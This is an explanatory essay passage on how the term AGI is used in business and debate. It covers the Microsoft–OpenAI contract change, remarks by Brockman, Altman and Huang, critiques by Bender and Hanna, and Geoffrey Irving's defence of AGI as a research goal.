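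Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger. When a reporter asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The contract change may help explain why he could speak so freely about AGI, since giving an opinion at a press briefing no longer risked a dispute with Microsoft.

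The term AGI still matters to investors, though how much is unclear. Musser writes that it has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, profits if people believe more chips will produce more intelligence. TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded as if he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". His financial interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't make his claim that AGI has arrived false. Investors did not care about his announcement, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

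OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly before the launch that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that declaring it achieved would have no significance. Toby Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term, but told Information Age that it was not so meaningless to OpenAI, which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was then worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public.

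The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the economic interests of those who claim to be building it, and that vague definitions help technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. A politician who expects AGI to solve climate change or homelessness may also feel less need to act now. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, the American programme of AI data centres, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had passed.

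In 2025 they described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, which is a poor description of what models could do by late 2026. Their point about vagueness doesn't depend on that description. Huang gave an undemanding definition in March and none in September, which fits that point well. OpenAI's launch posts fit it less well, because they contained benchmark results and did not use the term AGI.

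Vague promises can also distort public expectations. People who hear that machines now outperform humans at most work might expect widespread layoffs, but the evidence that Huxiu cites is mixed. A European Central Bank survey found that companies using AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. However, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected.

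The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers the complaint about vagueness by saying that a destination can be clear from afar but ambiguous close up. A traveller can head for a distant city without knowing which house on the outskirts is the first one in it. Similarly, researchers in 2002 could aim for machines far more general than Deep Blue without agreeing on where AGI would begin. Brockman described a similar experience when he told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI.

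Irving's reply is a good defence of AGI as a research goal and explains how people can disagree sincerely about Astra, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on the word at a particular moment. An investor who reads that AGI has arrived needs to know what the system can do, and two companies whose payments or rights depend on AGI need a boundary they can both identify. A fixed term gave Microsoft and OpenAI such a boundary without requiring them to define AGI.
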